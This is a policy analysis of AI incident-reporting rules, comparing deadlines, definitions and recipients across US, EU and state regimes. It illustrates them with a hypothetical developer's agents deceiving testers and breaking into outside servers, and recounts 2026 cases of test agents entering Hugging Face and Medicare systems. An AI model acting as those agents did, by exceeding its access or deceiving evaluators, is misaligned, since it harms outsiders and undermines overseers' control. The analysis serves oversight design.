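The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. The incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
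- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition usefully includes harm caused "indirectly", since a model usually harms people through something a human or another machine does next. Requiring an infrastructure disruption to be "irreversible" is less useful. Alder's outage wouldn't meet that requirement because service came back after six hours, but it would still be a reportable incident if a late referral had seriously harmed a patient. Two identical outages could therefore have different legal results.

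The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further on security by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents, including the exfiltration of weights by an intruder or by the model itself. A signatory would therefore report the theft. A developer that had not signed could argue that the Act's definition requires one of the listed harms, and that copying the weights is not clearly one of them.

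Signatories must also look beyond their own records for incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists media reports, research papers and incident databases among the sources they must follow. They must also let users and other companies report incidents to them. This would help in the break-in, where an administrator at the other company might notice first.

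The table compares the results. "Alder" in the last column means that Alder itself has the duty.

| Definition | Theft | Outage | Deception | Break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Yes | Probably not | No | Not Alder |
| NIS2, if Alder is a cloud provider | Yes | Yes | No | Not Alder |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | No | No | Arguable | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | No | Arguable | Alder, if it is a loss of control |
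| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | No | Yes | Alder |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | No | No | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | No | No | Alder, if the breach is serious |

No definition covers all four. The AI measures disagree about almost everything except the outage, which none of them covers.

### Ortega's national-security regime

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Ortega (2025) tries to define incidents without a general list of events. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system does not pose unacceptable risks. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case.

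Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that its model can't meaningfully help a technically skilled person who isn't a security expert to intercept and alter communications at critical infrastructure. The developer then finds such a person using the model to do this at an electricity substation. The claim now looks false, so the developer must report the incident, even if the substation is unharmed.

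The proposal has three phases. In the first, the developer prepares by writing the case. In the second, once an incident occurs, the developer notifies a government agency within a day, and the agency coordinates containment if other organisations are in danger. In the third, the agency can investigate the cause and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. In Ortega's worked example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to grid employees. The developer's case had relied on its safeguards, and the agency discovers a new way of getting past them. The agency then requires other developers to test their models against the same method.

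Ortega borrows from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, where operators already report many events that hurt nobody. In 2024, the operators of a nuclear plant in Connecticut told their regulator that a secondary containment system had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of an imminent meltdown. US laboratories report an engineered organism's escape from containment even if nobody came close to falling ill. Airlines report an in-flight fire whether or not it injures a passenger.

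People can also apply these rules quickly. Ortega contrasts them with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" harms such as death or the disruption of infrastructure. A developer's response team may have no water engineer on duty to judge whether an attack on a treatment plant meets that definition. If the rules already describe such a case, the team has less to decide during the emergency.

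A company can reduce the number of incidents it must report by making fewer claims. Ortega concedes this and suggests that the government review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". That would catch evasive developers, but it would lose much of the clarity that made the idea attractive. For an engineer, deciding whether an event weakens the claim of "acceptable" cyber risk is not much easier than deciding what is plausible. Ortega also leaves open how strong the evidence must be before a claim counts as weakened.

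The comparison with aviation also makes defining AI incidents look a little easier than it is. Regulators could list "in-flight fire" as a reportable incident because engineers had long known what brings aircraft down. Nobody has a list like that for AI agents, so deciding what to report would involve a lot of guesswork in the first few years.

Ortega's regime would probably cover Alder's theft if the case relied on safeguards, because a thief can run the model without them. It would cover the break-in if the case included the claim that agents stay within their permissions. It would not cover the deception, because the paper deals only with publicly released systems, though the paper notes that developers could also write cases for internal use. The outage is outside the regime's purpose.

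The idea is safest as an addition to a fixed list. A law could name the events that every developer must report, and also require a report when something undermines the written argument a developer relied on to release a model. This would cover unexpected events without letting the developer decide everything that must be reported.

### Reporting a dangerous capability before any incident

Under items C, D and E of the AI Incident Reporting Act, a developer would have to report that a model can do something dangerous, even if no incident has occurred.

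The main argument for requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities found before release is that it gives others time to prepare. Suppose Alder finds that an unreleased model can discover serious flaws in the software that controls water treatment plants. If the government learns this in March and Alder releases the model in September, the software's makers have six months to repair the flaws, perhaps with the model's help. If the government learns it from the first attack, they have no time to make repairs beforehand. Even if Alder never releases the model, a competitor may build a similar one within the year, possibly with fewer safeguards.

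It is much harder to say when a model gained a capability than when a theft happened. A model may fail a hacking test on Monday and pass it on Thursday because somebody gave it better tools. The phrase "could materially enable" is unclear about which of those results a developer must report, and by 2026 a cautious lawyer might report every new model under item C. The law would also need to require a minimum set of tests, or the developers who test most carefully would have the most to report.

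SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act already require large developers to send officials a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The same laws require developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. A drafter could combine the two duties by requiring a report when a model crosses one of those thresholds, before the developer gives more people access to it. The developer would still choose the thresholds, but officials could compare them across companies and question any that seemed suspiciously high.

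Such a report is also sensitive, because a description of flaws in water plants is useful to an attacker. The developer should therefore send the general finding through the normal channel and the technical details only to the agency that can get the flaws fixed.

### Too few reports or too many

The North American grid's reporting rules once defined incidents too narrowly. Utilities used to report only cyber incidents that had compromised or disrupted tasks needed for reliability, and in 2016 they reported none. That year, a federal response team handled 59 incidents in the energy sector. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the energy sector includes oil and gas companies, but a count of zero was hard to believe. In Order No. 848 of 2018, FERC told NERC to require reports of attempts as well, and utilities now set criteria for which attempts to report.

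California may get the same result. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents every year from 1 January 2027. If the count is zero, readers won't know whether developers had a safe year or the definition excluded everything that went wrong.

Wide definitions fail by requiring too many reports of harmless events. Item A of the AI Incident Reporting Act covers any attempt by a model to get around a safeguard. Suppose Alder's agents do 10 million jobs a day and try to bypass a restriction in one job out of 100,000. That makes 100 reportable events a day, or 36,500 a year, from a single company. Most would be the same harmless behaviour, such as retrying a blocked command. For comparison, CISA expected about 210,000 reports through 2033 from all the organisations that CIRCIA would cover.

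Under-reporting is currently a worse risk for AI than over-reporting. An agency can group duplicate reports or raise the threshold if it gets too many in the first year, but it can't recover records of an event it never heard about. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the European Commission's concern that evidence is often scattered and that companies may overwrite it before they know an incident has happened. There are also very few frontier developers, so even several thousand reports a year are manageable if most arrive as summaries.

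Even with a good definition, companies may be unwilling to report incidents. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal thinks it remains to be seen whether that holds in practice. The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar governments from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or take action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. That should encourage candour, but it seems too broad, since an agency that learned of a serious security weakness from a report would have to find the same facts elsewhere before it could bring a case over it.

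### A two-tier definition

The best compromise is to require individual reports of a few serious events and regular summaries of the rest. A draft could read:

> Under **Tier 1**, a covered developer must notify the authority when it reasonably believes that (1) a person or model has, without permission, copied or altered the weights of a covered model, or made a credible attempt to do so; (2) a covered model has, without permission, entered or damaged a computer system outside the developer, or has continued to act after staff tried to stop it; (3) a covered model has deceived staff or interfered with a control in a way that could have changed a safety decision, unless this happened only in a test designed to elicit it and does not suggest similar behaviour elsewhere; (4) a covered system has materially contributed to a death, a serious injury or more than $1 million in damage to others;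 or (5) a service has been unavailable or seriously unreliable for more than two hours, and an essential operator has told the developer that it depends on that service. Under **Tier 2**, it must include in a regular summary (a) events that only luck or the last working safeguard prevented from reaching Tier 1; (b) blocked attempts and minor failures, grouped by cause; and (c) any dangerous capability that crosses a threshold in its safety framework. It must also report a capability under (c) separately before it gives more people access to the model.

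All four of Alder's events would fall into Tier 1. The theft and the break-in qualify without proof of injury. The deception qualifies because a false score on a hacking test could have led Alder to release the model with weaker safeguards, and the developer no longer has to decide whether the risk was catastrophic. The outage qualifies because it lasted more than two hours and the hospitals had told Alder that they relied on the service. If the rule didn't require such notice from customers, Alder would have to guess which of its millions of customers were important.

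An employee who opens the wrong folder would not trigger a Tier 1 report, because access alone isn't enough. An agent that retries a blocked command inside Alder's own network would not trigger one either. If the agent retried 36,500 times for the same reason, the summary would list the retries as one entry with a count.

Paragraph (a) covers near misses that the AI Incident Reporting Act leaves out. Nuclear plant operators report when an emergency cooling system activates, even if it works, because regulators want to know how often the plant needed it. The same reasoning applies when three of Alder's safeguards fail and the fourth stops an agent from reaching the internet. It doesn't apply to a filter that refuses thousands of dangerous requests an hour and has other defences behind it, so paragraph (a) is limited to the last safeguard that worked.

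The $1 million figure is a guess, and the two-hour limit comes from banking, so a hospital regulator may want a shorter one. Nobody outside the developers knows how often their agents do any of these things, so once the authority has a year of summaries, it should be able to change both numbers and move a type of event from one tier to the other.

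## Setting the deadline, the report and the recipient

A law that defines a reportable incident must also set a deadline, list what the report must contain and name the authority that receives it. The event that starts the clock can matter as much as the number of hours, which legislators tend to argue about. A report due within 72 hours may arrive no sooner than one due within 15 days if the 72-hour clock starts later.

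### The deadlines

The infrastructure figures below come from the legal texts, including Delegated Regulation 2025/301 for DORA and, for US banks, the notification rule that banking regulators adopted in 2021. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI laboratory staff, sets out the deadlines in SB 53 and the EU Code. The Illinois deadline is in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, 2026).

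| Regime | Clock start | First report | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, US (not yet in force) | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; for ransoms, the payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | Promptly after substantial new information, until the incident is resolved |
| NIS2, EU | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | Fuller notice within 72 hours of awareness; final report a month after that notice |
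| DORA, EU | Classification as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | Second report within 72 hours of the first; final report a month later |
| SOCI Act, Australia | Awareness | 12 hours for a significant impact; 72 hours for a smaller one | A written record if the first report was oral |
| Hong Kong ordinance | Awareness | 12 hours if the core function is at risk; otherwise 48 hours | Written report within 14 days of awareness |
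| US bank rule | The bank's determination that it must notify | 36 hours | None |
| CIP-008-6, the grid standard | The utility's determination that it must report | 1 hour; for attempts, the end of the next day | Within 7 days of establishing new facts |
| SB 53, California | Discovery | 15 days | Optional amendments |
| RAISE Act, New York | Discovery, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | No fixed date |
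| SB 315, Illinois | Discovery, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | No fixed date |
| FRONTIER Act, US bill | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Amendments "as necessary" |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, US bill | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days | When material information becomes available |
| EU Code of Practice | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |

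A grid operator has one hour to report an incident, while a Californian AI developer has 15 days. The one-hour deadline is workable because the first report under CIP-008 only has to cover what the operator knows about the incident's impact, how the attacker got in and how far they reached. The hour also starts only after the operator has decided that the incident is reportable, which could take days.

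Some of the AI measures have a shorter deadline for emergencies. Under SB 53, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require faster reports of imminent or ongoing danger, but the Commerce Department would set the deadline.

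Ordinary deadlines are getting shorter too. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that an earlier federal proposal allowed 15 days and the FRONTIER Act cut this to 72 hours.

### When the clock starts

Suppose that on day 0, Alder's monitoring software flags a large transfer from the system that stores its model weights, and staff put it down to a faulty backup. On day 9, they discover that an intruder made the transfer and that it contained a complete model. On day 12, Alder's incident committee classifies the theft as reportable.

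| Time allowed | Due date if detection starts the clock (day 0) | If understanding does (day 9) | If classification does (day 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Day 0 | Day 9 | Day 12 |
| 72 hours | Day 3 | Day 12 | Day 15 |
| 7 days | Day 7 | Day 16 | Day 19 |
| 15 days | Day 15 | Day 24 | Day 27 |

If a legislature cut the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours but also started the clock at classification instead of detection, it would still get Alder's report on day 15, because the later start would add back the 12 days that the shorter deadline saved.

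Alder's report would probably be due on day 12 under CIRCIA and the FRONTIER Act, 72 hours after staff understood the theft. The deadline would be day 14 under the EU Code and day 16 under the AI Incident Reporting Act. SB 53 would cover this theft only if it led to an injury, in which case Alder would have until day 24.

DORA has the shortest deadline in hours among the EU regimes, but a report under DORA could arrive later than one under CIRCIA. A bank that classified an incident as major on the afternoon of day 12 would have four hours from then to report it. DORA also sets a limit of 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of the incident, but a bank that classifies the incident after those 24 hours still gets the four hours.

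Classification is a poor starting point for the reporting deadline because the company controls when it happens. A company that would rather not report can ask for another review or postpone the committee meeting. Detection is too early because monitoring software may raise thousands of alerts, and most will be false.

Reasonable belief is the best available option for starting the clock, but the wording matters. Under CIRCIA, the clock starts when a company "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred, so the company can argue that its managers hadn't formed a belief yet. The FRONTIER Act starts the clock when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", whether or not anyone formed that belief. Under that wording, if an Alder engineer saw on day 4 that the transfer had gone to an unknown server, a regulator could argue that the report was due on day 7.

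The bill's emergency rule is less carefully drafted. Its 24-hour reporting period starts when the developer "discovers" an incident that poses an imminent risk, which may be well after the developer has grounds to suspect one. In principle, the ordinary 72-hour period could end before the 24-hour period starts.

Whichever event starts the clock, a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The broadcaster CNA reports that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A reporting deadline must therefore be accompanied by a duty for developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs.

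### Reporting in stages

Staged reporting lets a company send a short warning before it fully understands an incident. Under NIS2, for example, the early warning covers whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The fuller notice adds a first assessment of severity and any technical traces of the attacker. The final report covers the likely root cause and what the company did about it.

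The FRONTIER Act is weaker on follow-up because it sets no date for a final report. A developer could send three lines on the third day and nothing more unless the Commerce Department asked. The AI Incident Reporting Act is better because it requires further reports and directs the department to plan for incomplete first reports.

A drafter could combine the best parts of these rules, using the Tier 1 incidents proposed earlier:

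A covered developer must send an **early warning** within 24 hours after any employee or contractor learns facts that support a reasonable belief that a Tier 1 incident has occurred. If the developer has not ruled out a possible Tier 1 incident five days after detecting it, it must send the warning then. It must send a **fuller notice** within 72 hours of the early warning, update it at least every four weeks, and send a **final report** within 60 days of resolving the incident. Each report must include what the developer knows at the time. Internal classification does not delay any of these deadlines.

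Under this rule, Alder would send its early warning by day 5 and its fuller notice by day 8, a day before it understood the theft. The fuller notice would be incomplete, but by then the authority could have asked other developers whether they had seen similar transfers.

The five-day limit would cause some false alarms. Developers should be able to withdraw a warning in a sentence or two, and the authority should not treat withdrawn warnings as evidence of bad security. Otherwise engineers will rule incidents out too quickly.

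Reporting within a week is soon enough when a model has gained a dangerous capability, provided the developer doesn't give anyone else access in the meantime, but a break-in that may still be going on needs to be reported sooner.

### What an AI incident report should contain

A report under the FRONTIER Act would include the date of the incident, the reason it counts as one and whether it involved internal use of a model. A report under the AI Incident Reporting Act would also include any known attacker, method of attack or failed safeguard. Neither bill specifically requires the report to include the version of the model involved, its tools or whether other copies behave the same way. The Commerce Department could add those details under either bill.

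Ordinary cyber incident forms don't fit these incidents well. According to MeriTalk, CISA's new form asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. An agent that finds a password and logs in to a stranger's server doesn't clearly belong in any of these categories, although "insider threat" might fit from the developer's point of view. Kodama and Chen note that the EU Code already counts a model that copies out its own weights as an insider threat.

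| Subject | Early warning | Fuller notice | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Its name and whether the public can use it | The exact version, its safeguards and any recent changes | Whether the developer changed or withdrew it |
| Access and tools | Whether it could reach the internet or outside systems | Its accounts, permissions and tools, and who granted them | How it got any access that staff had not intended |
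| Affected outsiders | Any the developer can already identify | What the model read, changed or damaged, and whom the developer has told | A full list, with confirmed harm |
| Containment | Whether the model is still running or still has access | What staff shut off and how they checked | Evidence that the fix works |
| Other copies | Whether the same version is running elsewhere | Results of a log search and repeat tests | How often the behaviour occurs before and after the fix |

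An adequate early warning about the break-in, in which Alder's agent used an old password to enter another company's server, could be very short. It would name the model and state that customers use the same version, that the agent read records on one outside server, that staff stopped it and cancelled the password, and that nobody has checked the other agents yet.

Because every copy of a model shares its flaws, Alder should search its logs for similar behaviour, then run the same version on the same task many times in a sealed environment.

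The authority should be careful with a result of "no recurrence". If a behaviour doesn't occur in *n* independent test runs, a common rule of thumb is that its true rate could still be as high as

3 / n

with 95 percent confidence. After 200 clean runs, the behaviour could still occur in 1.5 percent of similar jobs. If Alder's agents did 10,000 such jobs a day, that would be up to 150 break-ins. The report should therefore state how many tests the developer ran and how closely they matched the real task.

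The developer also needs to keep evidence of the incident. Signatories to the EU Code must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. The prompts, tool logs and any reasoning the model wrote are also worth keeping, because investigators may need them to tell whether a mistaken instruction or a flaw in the model caused the incident.

### Which authority should receive it

A cyber agency such as CISA is the natural recipient for reports of thefts or break-ins, because it can match them with other reports and warn likely targets. But it first needs the legal authority to require them. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. A cyber agency may also struggle to judge an incident in which a model deceived its testers and no outsider broke in.

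Developers in California report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and those in Illinois report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The emergency agencies know how to coordinate police, hospitals and fire services. That is useful when danger is imminent, but much less so for an ordinary Californian report that arrives 15 days after the incident is discovered.

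The FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act both give the Commerce Department a role. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that a new under secretary for AI security would receive reports under the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Secretary could then order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It makes sense to give the reports to the department that can act on them.

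The bill requires developers to send the urgent 24-hour report to a law enforcement agency instead of to Commerce, which might not hear about the danger until two days later. A developer could argue that it need not tell Commerce at all, because the ordinary reporting duty applies "except as provided in" the emergency paragraph. The bill should require developers to send urgent reports to both.

Capacity is another worry. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, also posted on LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". The bill's timetable supports this, since the under secretary would have to write three sets of regulations and set up the confidential reporting channels within 180 days of enactment.

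A sector regulator knows its own industry best. US banks report to their main federal regulator, which can quickly work out who else an outage might affect. New York has put its AI oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Experience with banks will help the office supervise large companies but will be of little use when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems.

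For a US law, the best recipient is probably a single AI office with technical staff and a duty to forward reports within hours. It could send reports of break-ins to CISA, reports of immediate dangers to the police and reports of outages to the relevant sector regulator. The developer would send one report, and an official would decide who else needs it.

The office should accept reports from outsiders too. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but it would only require Commerce to review developers' reports. A report from a researcher who traces an attack to a developer's agent should get the same attention as one from the developer, particularly when the developer hasn't noticed the attack.

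### Telling the people affected

A report to the government helps victims only if someone passes the warning on to them. Infrastructure laws mostly deal with this by requiring companies to tell their customers. NIS2 requires a company to tell its users if a significant incident is likely to affect its service. Under the US bank rule, a technology supplier must tell its bank customers as soon as possible about an incident that has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, its service for at least four hours.

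These rules wouldn't help the company whose server Alder's agent entered, because that company isn't Alder's customer. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act don't require Alder to notify it either.

Slow notice can also delay the victim's own reports. If the agent read Europeans' personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the victim to notify a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. Unless the victim spots the intrusion itself, those 72 hours won't start until Alder tells it.

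If a developer's model enters or damages an outsider's systems, an AI law should require the developer to notify that outsider within 24 hours of identifying them. The notice should include the times, network addresses and accounts involved, so the victim can find the activity in its own records. The police could ask for a short delay if the notice would tip off a criminal. The developer shouldn't be able to delay the notice just because its investigation is incomplete.

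Knowing whom to warn is harder after a theft of model weights, because the thief could use the model against anyone. Other developers should hear first, since the same intruder may be trying to break into their systems. Cloud companies might also notice someone trying to run the stolen model.

### Overlapping reports

If every measure in the deadline table applied, Alder would report the theft to CISA, to the EU's AI Office and probably to a national authority under NIS2. It would also report to the Commerce Department twice, under two bills with different deadlines. If someone later used the weights to injure a person, Alder might have to tell California, New York and Illinois as well.

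CIRCIA has one way to reduce this duplication. As National Law Review explains, CISA can make an agreement with another federal agency that collects substantially similar information and shares it. A report to that agency then counts as a report to CISA, but the company has to check that the agreement covers its case. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

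CIRCIA also requires the other agency's deadline to be similar to CIRCIA's. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would meet that requirement, but the seven days in the AI Incident Reporting Act probably wouldn't. If Congress passes both AI bills, it should at least give them the same deadline for reporting the theft of weights.

The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules. According to a summary from Trahan's office, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on incident reporting, and is aimed at laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports. Developers would have less paperwork, but a state that wanted a broader definition of an incident would have to persuade Congress to adopt it.

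In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run. Companies would use it to file the reports required by NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and the EU laws on digital identity and the resilience of critical entities. The proposal did not cover reports under the AI Act, so Alder would still have to report serious AI incidents separately.

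A portal also changes only where companies send their reports. Each law keeps its own definition of an incident, so a company's lawyers still have to work through all of the definitions before they know what to fill in. Agreeing on a common set of facts to report, such as those in the table of report contents, would save more time than a common portal.

### Confidentiality and legal protection

Developers have good reasons to fear sending a frank report. A journalist might obtain it, a competitor might learn a trade secret, or a victim's lawyer might use it in court. The AI Incident Reporting Act addresses all three risks by exempting reports from federal and state disclosure laws, preserving trade-secret and legal privilege, and keeping the reports out of civil and criminal cases against the developer.

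The protection covers the report and anything the developer creates solely to prepare it. It presumably doesn't cover the original logs, which the developer would have kept anyway. A hospital harmed by an agent could therefore still sue, but it would need to get the logs or other evidence independently.

The FRONTIER Act would let only officials who need the information see the reports, but its reporting section does not bar using a report in court. Allowing this is better for a regulator that needs to act on what it learns, but developers' lawyers would probably respond by making the reports shorter and vaguer. A reasonable compromise would keep reports out of private lawsuits while letting the regulator use them to order a fix.

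Reports also get harder to keep secret as more people receive them. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each report, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or ongoing. Under the FRONTIER Act, up to 50 state attorneys general might opt in. Both bills call for secure procedures, but a detailed description of how to steal model weights should go to far fewer people than a summary of the incident.

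Another way to encourage candour is to keep investigations of causes separate from punishment. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would set up a board at CISA to investigate major cyber and AI incidents. The board could recommend changes but not enforce them, and its findings would not make anyone liable. It would need a majority vote to open an investigation, so most reports would never reach it.

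### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency, protects companies that voluntarily share technical signs of an attack with each other or the government. CNA explains that it also protects them when they monitor their networks for defence in ways that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance laws.

The cyber sharing law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Thirty-five business associations asked Congress on 1 November to keep that provision. In July, the Senate failed to get enough votes to start debating its own version of the bill, for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity.

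Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, is another obstacle. He says any long-term renewal must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

Mandatory reports under SB 53 or CIRCIA will keep their legal basis even if the law expires. But its expiry would hinder the informal warnings that companies send each other in the first hours of an attack, which no reporting deadline can replace. Alder's lawyers might take a day to approve a warning that its security staff used to send in minutes.

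Even a renewed law might not protect every useful AI warning. Details of an intruder who stole model weights would fit its definition of a cyber threat, but an account of a model deceiving its testers might not. When renewing the law, Congress could explicitly cover warnings about dangerous model behaviour.

### National standards and the US task force

In October 2026, the Trump administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began by telling AI laboratories to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

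By its 12 November meeting, the task force was emphasising incentives more. CNA reports that Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also discussed how infrastructure operators could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

Officials asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, according to an unnamed official quoted by Bloomberg and cited in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The official said the threat of regulatory action might be discouraging companies from sharing important information.

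A temporary limit could lead developers to disclose incidents they have so far kept quiet about, which would help officials while they decide what the standards should cover. But federal agencies can only make promises about their own conduct. Without a statute, a victim could still sue and a state attorney general could still bring a case, so a cautious developer may continue to say very little.

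On 3 December, the task force met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) summarises the White House statement, which gives no date for the incident-reporting standards.

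## Two incidents of 2026 run through the rules

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered, without permission, the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it probably didn't require OpenAI to report either intrusion.

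### The Hugging Face timeline

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. They are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and let the evaluation continue |
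| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and shut the service down |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
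| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by an autonomous AI agent system running on an unknown model. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

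OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection together on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had left on an outside service, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation, but OpenAI doesn't say when.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood, two independent research organisations, to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore can't establish how well staff handled the alerts in May and June.

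### The Medicare timeline

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a Medicare statistics portal at about 4 or 5 am Australian Eastern Standard Time on 19 June and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the response using emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. (It was still 18 June in the US when the agent got in, so counting from the American date to the Australian one gives 84.)

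The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. That afternoon they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

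The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and a briefing for the minister described the incident as "low impact", with no regulatory implications.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

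Hugging Face found the attack a week before OpenAI understood it, while Services Australia didn't know about the Medicare breach until the developer wrote to it. A reporting law that relied only on victims would have missed the Medicare breach, and relying only on developers would have delayed reporting of the Hugging Face attack.

### Did SB 53 require a report?

OpenAI's revenue is far above the $500 million that makes a frontier developer "large", and it has almost certainly trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It is less clear whether every model involved passed that compute threshold. The Medicare agent ran on an unreleased model, and an internal prototype carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If either model was trained with less compute, OpenAI could argue that it had not lost control of a "frontier model", even though the company is covered.

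SB 53's definition of an incident includes internal use and has no separate test for which computer systems are covered, so OpenAI's evaluation environment didn't need to be a covered system. An infrastructure law might have excluded that environment, because OpenAI reports that the Hugging Face incident didn't affect its customers' data or the availability of its products.

The definition of a critical safety incident is the main obstacle. The items on stolen weights and loss of control don't apply because they require death or injury, and nobody was killed or injured. Whether the other two items apply is somewhat debatable.

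One type of reportable incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, meaning a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A lawyer might argue that the Hugging Face attack met that threshold because many companies depend on the platform, but the same argument would fail for a portal of Medicare statistics.

The deception item is more likely to apply, because the agents in the Hugging Face case subverted OpenAI's controls. California would have to show that they did so by deceiving OpenAI, and getting past a technical barrier isn't obviously deception. It would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents attacking another company for days without their developer noticing is reasonable evidence of that.

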